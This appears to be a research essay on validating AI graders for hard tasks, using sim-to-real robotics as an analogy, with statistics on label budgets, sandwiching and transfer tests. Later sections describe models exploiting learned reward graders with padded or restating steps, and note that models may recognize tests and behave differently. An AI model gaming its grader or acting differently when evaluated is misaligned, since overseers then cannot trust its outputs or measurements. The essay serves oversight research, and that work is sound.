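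Results conflict on whether to mix simulated and real data or train on the simulated data first and the real data last. Mixing worked better in the pushing experiments. But in *Sim-and-Human Co-training for Data-Efficient and Scene-Generalizable Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), robots trained in stages, with the real robot's data last, succeeded in 75% of trials in unfamiliar conditions, compared with 55% for robots trained on everything mixed from the start. The 55% figure has a standard error of about 11 points, so some of the difference could be chance.

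Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies*, suggest that mixing works best when simulated and real images produce similar but not identical features inside the policy. The policy turns each image into a set of these features, then chooses an action based on them. If simulated and real images produce completely different features, the policy learns nothing about one from the other. If the features are identical, the policy can't tell the two settings apart, which also hurt the pushing policies when the physics differed. In a small artificial example, how well the features lined up explained about half of the variation in error, while the proportion of real data explained about a fifth.

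Mixing simulated and real demonstrations can also make a policy worse. In *Zero-HLM*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid to pick up a banana, using 25 simulated demonstrations for the upper part of a table and 25 real ones for the lower part. On the upper part, the policy trained only on the simulated demonstrations succeeded in 4 of 5 trials, while the policy trained on both sets succeeded in 2 of 5. The researchers then replayed the simulated movements on the real robot and replaced the simulated images with real ones. A policy trained on this version succeeded in all 10 trials across both parts of the table. There were few trials, but the results suggest that the images caused the problem, not the movements.

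In the same study, policies trained only on simulated data did about as well as those trained on real data when each had 100 demonstrations per task (43.3% vs. 46.7%). With 800 simulated demonstrations, the simulation-trained policies reached 66.7%. The researchers had built the simulator from smartphone pictures of the actual room, so they had used real measurements for the scene, though not for the demonstrations.

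### Which robots graders resemble

Graders are probably more like the robots whose simulators were wrong in structure than like the pendulum, which differed from its simulator in two numbers. No similar list of numbers would turn textbook proofs into research proofs, or account for hard tasks without clear criteria.

If this is right, the developer should keep some variation in the training data after collecting a few expert labels, rather than stopping as in the pendulum result, to protect against differences they haven't identified. They should choose the ranges of variation by the grader's accuracy on labeled hard tasks, as in AdaptSim, and not only by how similar the training data looks.

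This is a judgment, because there is no agreed way to measure how far hard tasks are from checkable ones, and it may be wrong for some tasks. For example, a large program made of ordinary functions might differ from a small one mainly in its length and the number of connections between its parts. A developer can measure both, so the task would be more like the pendulum.

Suppose the developer adjusts the training data to match the hard tasks in every property they can measure, then uses expert labels to check the grader's accuracy on hard tasks. If the grader does almost as well on these as on new checkable tasks, those properties probably explained most of the earlier difference in accuracy. If it is still much less accurate on hard tasks, the training data may be missing something important, or the hard tasks may just be harder to grade.

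The pendulum, SimOpt and AdaptSim experiments all show that a few early measurements can help more than a much wider range. This supports using the first expert labels to find out how the hard tasks differ from the easy ones before generating a lot more training data.

### Dividing up the expert labels

A developer can use expert labels in four ways. The label counts in this table are rough and come from the calculations below, not from experiments on graders:

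| Use | Counterpart in robotics | Labels needed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding which property causes failures | Real trials under changed conditions | About 50 for a large effect | Mistaking chance for a cause |
| Setting the ranges | SimOpt and AdaptSim | 50 or more flawed answers | Missing rare errors |
| Training | Mixing real and simulated data | Whatever remains | Learning the experts' mistakes |
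| Held-out testing | Real trials of the finished policy | About 200 | Reusing the test to choose a grader |

A developer can use the same labels to find out why the grader failed, choose the ranges, and then train the grader. The test labels have to be separate, so the main decision is how many to set aside.

**Testing.** If a grader is right on a share p of n labeled answers, the 95% margin of error is approximately:

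margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If a grader's measured accuracy is 70% on 50 expert labels, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 57% to 83%. If the grader is only worth using above 60%, you can't tell from those labels whether to use it. With 200 labels, the range narrows to about 64% to 76%, which is entirely above 60%.

Choosing a grader by its test score biases that score upward. Suppose a developer trains 20 graders that are all 70% accurate and make independent errors. On a test with 50 labels, the best will score about 82% on average, by luck. Real graders tend to make some of the same errors, which reduces this effect. The developer should still use other labels to choose between graders, and save the test for the one they choose.

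**Finding failures.** A small number of labels can reveal a large problem. If a grader is right on 85% of 25 short answers and 50% of 25 long ones, the difference is 35 points, with a margin of error of about 24 points. Detecting a 10-point difference, such as 80% against 70%, would take about 140 labels in each group.

Developers can find some of a grader's failures without experts. They can take an answer to a hard task, change only its formatting, and have the grader judge both versions. If the verdicts differ, one of them must be wrong, even if nobody knows which. Expert labels are therefore more useful for testing properties that might change the correct verdict.

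**Setting the ranges.** The developer can measure length and format without experts, but needs experts to find out what kinds of mistakes the answers contain. If 5% of flawed answers contain a type of error, a sample of 20 flawed answers has a 64% chance of including at least one example, and a sample of 50 has a 92% chance. For an error in 1% of flawed answers, a sample of 50 has only a 39% chance. The developer should therefore include errors they can think of as well as those they have seen. Even so, a small sample could be valuable, since Checkervarty's probes improved when a language model read some real examples before generating new ones.

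A developer could also practice this step on checkable tasks, as AdaptSim does in simulation. For example, they could pretend that geometry problems are uncheckable, train a grader on other subjects, and use 50 geometry labels to adjust the training data. They could then use the remaining geometry labels to test whether the adjustment worked. After repeating this with several subjects, the developer would have a better idea of which adjustments to try on the real hard tasks.

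**Training.** The results on mixed robot data suggest combining a few expert labels with many cheap ones, but this is an inference, and the best proportion may be very different for graders. Suppose a developer has 100 expert labels and 10,000 cheap ones and wants expert labels to make up a quarter of the training examples. For every pass through the cheap labels, the grader will train on each expert label about 33 times. It may memorize those labels, including any the experts got wrong. In Hase and colleagues' experiments, such errors could make hard data less useful than easy data.

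Experts may also apply a different standard from the cheap labels. They might reject a proof with a missing step, while the cheap labels only record whether the final answer was correct. A grader that can't tell which labels came from experts could learn a confused mixture of the two standards, much like a policy that can't tell simulated images from real ones. The developer could tag each training example with the source of its label, and use the expert tag when grading hard tasks. They could test this by training one grader on cheap labels, one on both kinds of label without tags, and one on both kinds with tags, then comparing the three on held-out expert labels.

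A few dozen labels are probably better used to correct a grader than to retrain it. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a similar approach for simulators whose basic assumptions are wrong. Engineers keep the simulator and train a small model to correct its predictions. For a fast drone, for example, the model can add the aerodynamic forces that the simulator leaves out. The simplest correction to a grader is to change the score above which it accepts an answer. This requires estimating only one number, but it can't help a grader that ranks wrong answers above right ones.

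Experts' mistakes also distort the test. If a grader is right 80% of the time, the expert is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will agree on 74% of answers (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). The grader will look 6 points worse than it is, and more labels from the same expert won't fix this. If the grader and the expert tend to make the same mistakes, the grader can look better than it is.

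The developer can estimate how often experts are wrong by having two of them independently label some of the same answers. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will disagree on 18% of answers. A much higher rate means the labels are less reliable or the experts are using different standards. A low rate is less informative, because the experts may make the same mistakes.

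With 300 labels, a developer could reasonably set aside 200 at random for testing and use the other 100 to find failures, set the ranges and then train. With only 50, looking for large failures would usually be better than estimating the grader's accuracy to within 13 percentage points. The developer would then have little evidence that the grader was accurate enough to rely on, and should use it only where people can catch its mistakes.

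## Testing whether a grader transfers before relying on it

A developer with several trained graders may have to choose one. The simplest way is to pick the one that scores highest on checkable tasks. This works only if graders that do better on checkable tasks also tend to do better on hard ones. They may not, because a grader can become more accurate on checkable tasks by using methods that fail on other tasks. Roboticists have the same problem when they compare policies in a simulator, and they have measured how often the comparison is wrong.

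### Robots that slid along walls

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) tested whether results in the Habitat simulator could predict which navigation policies would work best on a real robot. The year before, a public competition had taken place entirely in Habitat.

Researchers trained nine policies to steer a small wheeled robot to a given point. The policies differed in their sensors and in the simulator settings used for training. The researchers tested them in a real room, 6.5 by 10 meters, that none of the policies had seen. They arranged cardboard obstacles there in three layouts, scanned each layout with a 3D camera, and loaded the scans into the Habitat simulator. Each policy made the same five trips three times in each layout, both in the real room and in its simulated replica. This came to 810 runs, and the 405 in the real room took about 40 hours.

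A run succeeded if the robot stopped within 20 cm of its goal. In simulation, all but one of the policies succeeded nearly every time, but their success rates on the real robot varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18, so simulated success was almost useless for choosing a policy.

One cause was the way Habitat handled collisions. A simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it, and the policies had learned to exploit this by pushing into obstacles and sliding around them. These policies failed on the real robot, which stopped when it touched something. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line, so the recorded routes of some policies were shorter than the shortest possible one.

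The researchers then changed two settings in the test simulator, without retraining the policies. They turned sliding on or off and tried 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. The highest correlations came with no sliding and no random error:

| Measure | Competition settings | Best settings found |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation for success rate | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation for path efficiency | 0.603 | 0.875 |
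| Pairs of policies in the wrong order, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |

Path efficiency gives a successful run less credit the longer its route, and the last row ranks the policies by it.

The correlation of 0.844 is probably higher than a new test would give, because Kadian and colleagues chose the settings using the same real runs they used to measure the improvement. Turning off sliding is easy to justify, since the real robot can't slide. Removing the random error is harder to justify because real movements vary, and they suspect that their model of the errors was wrong. A fairer test would use one room to choose the settings and another, with different policies, to measure the correlation. Nine policies are also too few for a precise estimate. By the usual formula, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.41 to 0.97 for the higher correlation and −0.55 to 0.75 for the lower one.

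Graders may learn a shortcut similar to wall-sliding. On an easy problem, a grader can work out the answer itself and reject any solution that ends differently, without checking the steps. This could score well on grade-school mathematics but would fail on problems the grader can't solve. Zhou and colleagues found signs of this shortcut on hard problems. In 39.1% of the cases where graders wrongly rejected a correct solution, they had made a mistake in working out their own answer. A developer can make the shortcut fail in a test by including solutions that reach the right answer through a flawed step.

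### Measuring whether two tests agree

Kadian and colleagues introduced the sim-to-real correlation coefficient for this study. If policy i scores s_i in simulation and r_i in reality, and s̄ and r̄ are the averages over all the policies, then:

SRCC = Σ (s_i − s̄)(r_i − r̄) ÷ √[ Σ (s_i − s̄)² × Σ (r_i − r̄)² ]

*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) describes two weaknesses of the correlation coefficient. It measures how close the points are to a straight line, so it can penalize a simulator that ranks every policy correctly. And if the policies are about equally good in reality, small chance differences can change it a lot. Correlating the ranks instead of the scores fixes only the first problem, because swapping two nearly equal policies then counts as much as swapping a good one and a bad one.

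They proposed the *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV) as an additional measure. Whenever the simulator puts two policies in the wrong order, the violation is the difference in their real performance. Each policy gets the largest violation among its pairs, or 0 if all its pairs are in the right order, and the MMRV is the average over the policies:

MMRV = (1 ÷ N) × Σ_i max_j |r_i − r_j|, counting only pairs in the wrong order

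An MMRV of 0 means perfect agreement on the order. Based on the averages Kadian and colleagues published, the new settings lowered the MMRV for path efficiency from about 0.11 to 0.04.

Both measures work for graders if checkable tasks take the place of the simulator. Here is an invented example with five graders:

| Grader | Accuracy on checkable tasks | Accuracy on hard tasks | Largest violation |
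|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| D | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| E | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.11 |

B's largest violation, for example, is with E, which scores higher on checkable tasks but 9 points lower on hard ones. The correlation is about −0.41 and the MMRV is 0.088. A developer who chooses by the checkable score will pick E, which is the worst grader on hard tasks and 11 points less accurate there than C.

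This could happen if graders A, B and C improved by learning to follow arguments, while D and E improved by learning that long answers are usually wrong. Among graders A to D, the correlation is 0.57. A developer who had tested only those four might have trusted the checkable score and switched to E when it became available.

With only five graders, a correlation has to be beyond about ±0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so −0.41 alone would be weak evidence. The MMRV is also uncertain with so few graders, but it is easier to use because it measures how much a wrong choice could reduce accuracy.

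Real graders can have the same problem. Of the six process reward models that Zheng and colleagues tested, Skywork-PRM-7B did best on grade-school problems, but on Omni-MATH it scored 23 points lower than the runner-up. Calculated from the published scores, the correlation between the two sets is 0.55 across the six graders and the MMRV is about 11 points, though Skywork's cutoff may account for part of this.

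For the 19 general-purpose models prompted to act as critics, the correlation was 0.92. But these models' grade-school scores ranged from 8 to 93, while the process reward models' ranged from 39 to 71, and graders that differ a lot are easier to rank. A developer choosing among several good graders will probably see a narrower range of scores, more like that of the process reward models.

A test can also predict one use of a grader better than another. Scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025) strongly predicted how well reward models selected the best of several answers, but results in reinforcement learning also depended on whether the reward model and the policy came from the same model family. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) cites evidence that a reward model's accuracy at ranking answers often correlates poorly with the performance of the language model trained on its scores. The developer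 should therefore test the grader in the way they plan to use it.

Graders can also mislead developers about other models. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) used a grader's verdicts to rank language models at mathematics. The rank correlation with the true order was 0.813 on one competition but 0.753 and 0.734 on two harder ones. For rankings based on known answers, the correlation stayed above 0.80 on all three.

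### What newer robot simulators can predict

Some simulators now predict very well how policies rank in the real world. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) built replicas of real scenes from videos and tested five types of policy on seven tasks. Its results had an average correlation of 0.911 with real results and an MMRV of 0.018. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) found a correlation of 0.96 for picking up objects, but its result for opening and closing things was less certain because there were fewer real trials.

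*RoboWorld* (2026) uses a neural network to generate video of what the robot would see after each action, instead of calculating the physics. Its results for eight policies correlated at 0.989 with a leaderboard of real trials, according to the overview *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026). Agreement improved as the researchers added trials from more varied scenes and tasks.

A simulator can rank policies correctly and still be wrong about how often they succeed. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) tested five policies on a cheap robot arm and found the same order in simulation and reality, but the simulator overstated their success rates by 9 to 31 points. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success was usually 7 to 14 points too low. A grader's developer needs to know how accurate each grader is as well as how they rank, because even the best of five may not be accurate enough to use. Hickok's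 ranking is also uncertain, because although the measured ranking error (MMRV) was 0, its 95% range went up to 0.169.

Good agreement in one study may not carry over to the next. Li and colleagues had reported strong correlations for SIMPLER, their own set of simulated tests. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) describes a later test of SIMPLER and two other simulators, with five newer policies and 1,115 real trials. The researchers made four kinds of change to the tasks and measured the rank correlation with the real results for each:

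| Change in the test | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Positions of objects | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Wording of instructions | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Unfamiliar objects | 0.5 | not tested | 0.7 |

The individual numbers are rough because there were only five policies, with five real trials per policy on each task. But SIMPLER's average of 0.4 is far below what its developers' results would suggest. Ranawaka and colleagues found something similar for another simulator, PolaRiS. Its average correlation was more than 0.59 lower than SimFoundry's when the policies did not first train briefly in the simulator, a step that improves the correlation. Hickok concludes that a simulator's predictions hold only for the setup and policies that researchers have checked. If this is also true of graders, a checkable test that ranked last year's graders correctly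 may not do the same for this year's.

In REALM, the best of the three simulators, policies also failed for the same reasons as in reality. Unfamiliar objects reduced performance most, followed by new positions, while changes in appearance hardly mattered. A grader's developer could similarly compare the types of errors it makes on easier and harder tasks. If it mostly misses wrong calculations on the easier tasks and circular arguments on the harder ones, its score on the easier tasks is probably a poor guide to how well it grades the harder ones.

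Briefly training the policies in the simulator made REALM's rankings more accurate. Ten demonstrations per task gave the best agreement with reality. With 20, the weaknesses seen in simulation matched the real ones less well than with no training, perhaps because the policies had started to memorize the simulated tasks. By analogy, a few practice examples could help a grader get used to a test's format, but too many could hide the weaknesses the test is meant to find.

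### Correcting a cheap test with a few real trials

Developers can combine many cheap results with a few reliable ones. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, ran some trials both in simulation and on a real robot, and used the difference to correct a much larger set of simulated trials:

estimate = average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) in the paired trials

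The same formula works for a grader. Suppose it accepts 80% of a model's answers to 5,000 hard questions. Experts check 100 other answers, drawn at random from the same source, and find 70 correct. The grader accepts 82 of those 100, which is 12 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate is 80 − 12 = 68%.

Badithela and colleagues used 60 paired trials. When the correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.59 or 0.72, the method matched the precision of real trials alone with 20 to 25% fewer real trials. When the correlation was about −0.05, it saved no real trials. In the simple version above, if the grader's verdicts vary as much as the experts' labels, the method helps only when the correlation is above 0.5. The method can reduce the number of expert labels needed, but the developer still needs them for a random sample of the tasks in question.

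### Where the right answers can come from

All these measures require the right verdict on at least some hard tasks or stand-ins for them. There are four main sources:

| Source | Example | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld answers | Olympiad problems, for a grader trained on school problems | A right final answer can hide a flawed argument |
| Experts who know more than the overseers | Cryptographers check a grader that general programmers trained | Experts can share a blind spot |
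| Formal proof | A program checks every step of a translated proof | Many claims have no agreed formal version |
| Later outcomes | A forecast comes true, or a bug appears in use | Slow, and often available only for answers that someone acted on |

Withheld answers take the least work to obtain, but the grader may have seen published problems in pretraining, so new problems are better. Formal proof is the most reliable check, but a failure to find a proof doesn't show that a claim is false. If a developer tests a grader only on answers that someone has proved formally, the sample may contain too many tidy arguments.

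The grader can bias the data on later outcomes. If a company runs only the programs that its grader accepts, it will discover some of the bad programs the grader accepted but none of the good ones the grader rejected. If the company also ran a random sample of the rejected programs in a safe test environment, it would have evidence about both kinds of error.

Tests that use experts often follow a design called *sandwiching*, which Cotra proposed in 2021. The model has to be more capable at some task than one group of people but less capable than another group, the experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help. When they think they have succeeded, the experts check the results.

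Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simplified version. People answered multiple-choice questions with the help of a chatbot that often made mistakes. One set came from specialized exams (MMLU). The other was about short stories of around 5,000 words (QuALITY), which the participants had only five minutes to search for the answer. This table shows the percentage of correct answers:

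| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Chatbot alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Person with chatbot | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with chatbot, weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

Participants and the chatbot did better together than either did alone, but the participants were often too confident. When the combined vote had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. Participants sometimes accepted a false claim because it sounded plausible and they didn't know enough to check it.

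The experiment was easier than real oversight in some ways. Participants learned the right answer after each question, so they could see which strategies worked. The researchers also used existing answer keys instead of experts and left out two of the ten participants because they did so well without the chatbot.

A developer could sandwich a grader by asking general programmers to train one for cryptographic code and decide for themselves when it was ready. Cryptographers would then measure its accuracy and compare it with that of a grader trained on their own labels. After repeating this in several subjects, the developer would know how often non-experts declare a bad grader ready. The developer can't measure this on hard tasks, where nobody can correct the non-experts.

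### A test with rising difficulty

These results suggest the following test. No one seems to have tried the whole procedure on graders.

1. Collect tasks with known answers and sort them into levels of difficulty. Consider how often models fail and how often ordinary reviewers disagree with experts, since Kordi and colleagues found that human ratings are a poor guide to what models find hard.
2. Train the graders on the lowest levels and use the middle levels to choose between them. Calculate the correlation and the MMRV between levels, to see whether the easier ones pick the right grader for the harder ones. Set aside some answers at each middle level to measure the chosen grader.
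3. Give the labels for the top level to someone who isn't working on the grader. Include answers from models at least as strong as the one it will oversee.
4. Before looking at the top level, write down the lowest acceptable accuracy. Also predict the grader's score there from its scores on the middle levels.
5. Run the chosen grader on the top level once. Measure how many flawed answers it catches and how many sound ones it accepts, because a single accuracy figure can hide a serious weakness in one of them.
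6. Stop trusting the grader at the first level where the lower end of either 95% range is below the minimum. If its top-level score is well below the prediction, don't use the trend to guess how it will do on harder tasks, even if it passed.
7. If the result leads to any change in the grader, treat the top level as a middle level from then on, and find a new top level.

Suppose the grader has to catch at least 80% of flawed answers, and the developer has 200 of them at each level. In this invented example, it accepts enough sound answers throughout:

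| Level | Flawed answers caught | 95% range | Trust the grader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 93% | 89–97% | Yes |
| 4 | 90% | 86–94% | Yes |
| 5, held out | 84% | 79–89% | No |

The grader caught more than 80% of the flawed answers at level 5, but its true rate could still be below 80%. If it caught the same share of 400 flawed answers, the range for its true rate would be about 80.4 to 87.6%, and it would just pass. The developer should decide the number of answers in advance, because repeatedly adding answers until a grader passes will eventually let some bad graders pass by luck.

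### Above the top level

Even if the grader passes at every level, the test covers only tasks whose right answers someone could establish. No one can do this for the hard tasks, which may also lack clear criteria or contain errors that every available expert would miss. Graders that agree at all five levels could still disagree on harder tasks.

The trend doesn't reliably predict the catch rate at the next level of difficulty either. A rate that goes from 93% to 90% to 84% might then fall to 75% or to 40%. Bowman and colleagues likewise did not think their sandwiching results showed that the method would work for more capable systems.

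A developer who has correctly predicted the grader's score at several new top levels of difficulty has some reason to expect the next prediction to be close, especially if the tasks get harder only by getting longer. That reason weakens with each further step, and the developer can't check the prediction on tasks without known answers. They can still look for signs of failure, such as verdicts that change when only the formatting does. But a grader can be consistent and still wrong, so finding no such signs doesn't justify trusting it on harder tasks than the test supports.

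## What happens when a model is optimized against the grader

A grader that passes every test can still become unreliable once a developer uses its verdicts to select answers or train a model, because both uses favor answers that the grader scores highly, including some wrong ones. The problem is worst on hard tasks, where right answers are rare.

### Why an accurate grader can accept mostly wrong answers

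Suppose a grader accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. If p is the share of all answers that are right, then:

share of accepted answers that are right = p ÷ (p + 0.01 × (1 − p))

| Right answers overall | Right answers among those accepted |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |

In the last row, 100 of the 100,000 answers are right. The grader accepts all 100, along with 999 wrong ones. It is the same grader as in the first row, but the task is harder, so there are more wrong answers for it to accept.

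Retrying until the grader accepts an answer doesn't help. On tasks like those in the last row, a model will need about 91 attempts on average, and the accepted answer will be wrong 91% of the time.

Training can make this worse by raising the grader's false-acceptance rate above 1%. A model rewarded for each accepted answer will write more of whatever the grader accepts. If the grader ends up accepting 10% of the model's wrong answers, and the model produces no more right answers than before, only about 1% of the accepted answers in the last row will be right.

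Right answers can be this scarce in practice. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained a small language model on mathematics problems with known answers. Even after the model had trained once on all of DAPO-MATH, a difficult collection, it got 78% of the problems wrong on every attempt.

### Robots that exploit the simulator

Roboticists have seen the same effect when they search for the policy with the highest simulated score. In *Crossing the Reality Gap*, Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) used an evolutionary algorithm to search for the two-parameter gait that would carry a small four-legged robot farthest in 10 seconds of simulation. Over ten runs, the best gaits covered an average of 1,294 mm in simulation but 411 mm on the real robot.

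Only two numbers varied, so the researchers could map the results by trying 5,500 gaits in simulation and 5,500 on the robot. Many gaits covered more than 900 mm in both, so the simulator was accurate for part of the range. But it was poor at predicting when a foot would slip, and some of its highest scores went to gaits that depended on these errors. Nothing in the simulation steered the algorithm away from those gaits, just as nothing in Habitat steered policies away from sliding along walls.

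Random variation in the simulator doesn't remove the problem. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, showed that training on a limited number of simulator versions makes the result look too good on average, even if the errors in the simulator's parameters are as likely to be too high as too low. They call this the *simulation optimization bias*:

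bias = E[ best average score on n sampled versions ] − best true average score ≥ 0

Here E is the average over all samples of n versions that training might draw. The first term is too high because the policy can adapt to chance features of the sample it was trained on.

They illustrate this with a catapult that is either on Mars or on Venus. Its passenger wants to fly as low as possible and can adjust only the spring. In a simplified version with invented numbers, the two planets are equally likely, and the ideal spring setting is 0 on Mars and 1 on Venus. The height in meters is 100 times the square of the error in the setting. The best compromise is 0.5, which gives 25 m on either planet.

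Suppose the passenger has practiced only once, on Mars. They will choose 0 and expect to stay on the ground, but the average height over both planets will be 50 m. After ten practice launches on randomly chosen planets, the passenger will, on average, expect their best setting to give a height of 22.5 m, while the true height will be 27.5 m. The error shrinks from 50 m to 5 m but is still optimistic.

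The true best score is unknown, so Muratore and colleagues estimate how far a policy falls short of it:

estimated gap = best average score on n versions − this policy's average score on the same versions

To estimate the first term, the engineer trains another policy on those n versions. If the new policy does much better on them than the old one, the old one has probably overfit to its own training versions. The estimate is too high on average, so a low value is reassuring. The algorithm stops training once the estimated gap is small enough. Its policies controlled two real balancing machines without further training.

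However, the method assumes that the real world comes from the same distribution as the simulations. If every simulation lets a robot slide along walls, a policy that slides will score well in all of them, and the estimated gap will be close to zero.

### Models that exploit a learned grader

Agrawal and colleagues compared several ways of rewarding a 1.5-billion-parameter model for its solutions to MATH problems. One reward came from an exact checker that compared the final answer with the known one. The other came from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the best process reward model in the earlier ProcessBench comparison. In the simplest version of this second reward, a solution's reward was the product of its step scores.

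| Reward in training | Accuracy on GSM8K | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact checker | 71.1% | 39.8% |
| Grader, product of step scores | 31.2% | 14.2% |
| Grader, steps compared across solutions | 67.7% | 34.0% |
| Exact checker, with the product used only when every solution is wrong | 71.0% | 39.6% |
| Exact checker, with step comparisons used only when every solution is wrong | 72.1% | 41.6% |

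When the product was its only reward, the model solved fewer than half as many problems as it did with the exact checker. The grader was unsafe to train against even though it had scored well on ProcessBench.

The researchers also trained models on only the problems the small model had never solved. The grader's scores rose quickly, but the share of correct answers hardly changed. The wrong solutions that scored high tended to have more words and steps than those that scored low, and they repeated certain stylistic and structural words. One high-scoring wrong solution began with a step that only restated the problem. Such a step can't contain a mathematical error, which may be why a grader that scores steps separately tends to score it highly.

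The problem became clear when a second grader, Math-Shepherd, which had not been used in training, scored the solutions. Solutions from the model trained on the product averaged 0.51 with the training grader but only 0.03 with Math-Shepherd. Solutions from the full method, in the table's last row, averaged 0.20 and 0.14. Agrawal and colleagues take this as a sign of better reasoning. But the two models' answers were correct about equally often (1.7% and 1.6%), and Math-Shepherd was one of the weakest graders in ProcessBench, so the comparison is better evidence that the first model exploited its grader than that the second reasoned well.

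Exploitation isn't always so damaging. In the same study, a model with 7 billion parameters lost less than one percentage point on either test when the product replaced the exact checker. It was right more often to begin with, and the researchers trained only a small set of added weights, which may have limited how far it could change. Even an exploited grader can train a model better than an exact checker when there are almost no right answers to reward. After training on only the unsolved problems, the small model scored 36.4% on MATH500 with the product as its reward and 20.0% with the exact checker.

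The method in the third row of the table is the most relevant to hard tasks because it needs no exact checker. It credits each step with the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps, and the training algorithm compares this total with the average over eight solutions to the same problem. A habit that raises all eight totals equally therefore earns no reward, but one that appears in only some of the solutions still does, and adding up later scores could itself favor longer solutions. The result was much better than with the product, but worse than with the exact checker alone.

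### Comparing the remedies

A developer can respond to this in four main ways:

| Remedy | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the grader on the model's new answers | Reliable labels for those answers | The model finds new mistakes |
| Combine several graders | Graders that make different mistakes | The model finds mistakes they share |
| Limit the optimization | A way to choose the limit | The model doesn't learn to solve hard tasks |
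| Check samples by hand | Experts who can judge the answers | The experts miss the same errors |

**Retraining.** The answers that a grader accepts are a good place to look for its mistakes. In the example with one right answer in a thousand, the grader would wrongly accept about one of 100 randomly chosen answers, but about 91 of 100 accepted answers would be wrong. Experts can label the accepted answers, and the developer can add them to the grader's training data. This resembles OpenAI's practice of having contractors insert bugs that an existing critic missed, except that here the errors come from the model.

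But the next round of training will search for the grader's remaining mistakes. If the developer uses another model's labels instead of experts', training can drift away from correct answers. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* warns that policies and graders that develop together can adapt to each other while performance by any independent standard stalls or declines. The developer therefore needs some labels from outside the training loop after every round.

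**Combining graders.** Suppose a second grader also accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, and the developer keeps only the answers that both accept. If the graders' mistakes are independent, both will accept only 0.01% of wrong answers. Even when one answer in a thousand is right, 91% of the accepted answers will then be right. But if the second grader accepts half of the wrong answers that the first accepts, only 17% will be right. Two graders trained on the same labels could easily share this many mistakes.

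Training against both graders also encourages the model to find the mistakes they share. A developer with several graders could leave one out of training and watch its scores, as Agrawal and colleagues did with Math-Shepherd. If the training graders' scores rise while the left-out grader's scores fall, the developer should stop training and have experts look at the answers. If all the scores rise, the model may be improving, or it may have found a mistake that all the graders share.

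**Limiting optimization.** Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward as the model moves away from its original behavior:

training reward = grader's score − β × distance from the original model

The distance measures how much the probabilities of the model's words have changed, and a larger β keeps the model closer to where it started. Agrawal and colleagues trained their small model with β set to zero, which removes the penalty. The penalty might have prevented some of the damage, but they didn't test this.

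Stopping early has a similar effect. On checkable tasks, a developer can find the point where the grader's score keeps rising but the number of right answers doesn't, and stop there. That point is harder to find on hard tasks, and the model may reach it sooner, because the grader makes more mistakes on them. If the limit is strict, it will also prevent the model from learning to solve hard tasks that require a very different kind of answer from the ones it usually writes.

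Mouret and colleagues showed that a few reliable checks can improve optimization in a simulator. Every 20 generations, their algorithm ran one gait on the real robot, choosing the one least like the rest. It used these tests to predict how much the simulated and real movements of any other gait would differ, then looked for gaits with both a high simulated score and a small predicted difference. With about ten real tests, it found gaits that went farther on the real robot than those from any other method they tried, including one that used 20 real tests and no simulator.

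They argue that it is easier to learn where a simulator fails than to learn how well every gait will work. A rule as simple as distrusting very rapid movements might be enough. Similarly, a few dozen expert checks might show that a grader is unreliable on solutions with more than 50 steps, even if they are far too few to train a better grader. But the gaits had only two settings, while a language model can change its answers in far more ways, so it may later exploit grader mistakes that the experts didn't find.

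Hand checks also let the developer estimate the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If experts check 60 randomly chosen accepted answers and find none wrong, that share is probably below 5%. The estimate applies only to the version of the model that wrote those answers, so the developer should repeat the check as training continues.

The four remedies work best together, but only hand checks can show whether the others are working. Hand checks also become less reliable as tasks get harder for the experts. While experts can still judge the answers, a developer who can get only a few labels should use them on the newest accepted answers. If experts can't judge these, it would be safer to use the grader only to rank a small number of answers, and not to train against it.

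### Models that recognize a test

Lessons from robotics can help here because optimization exploits a simulator's errors in much the same way as it exploits a grader's. But a capable language model may notice signs that someone is testing it and behave differently as a result, whereas physical conditions, such as how slippery a floor is, don't change in response to a test.

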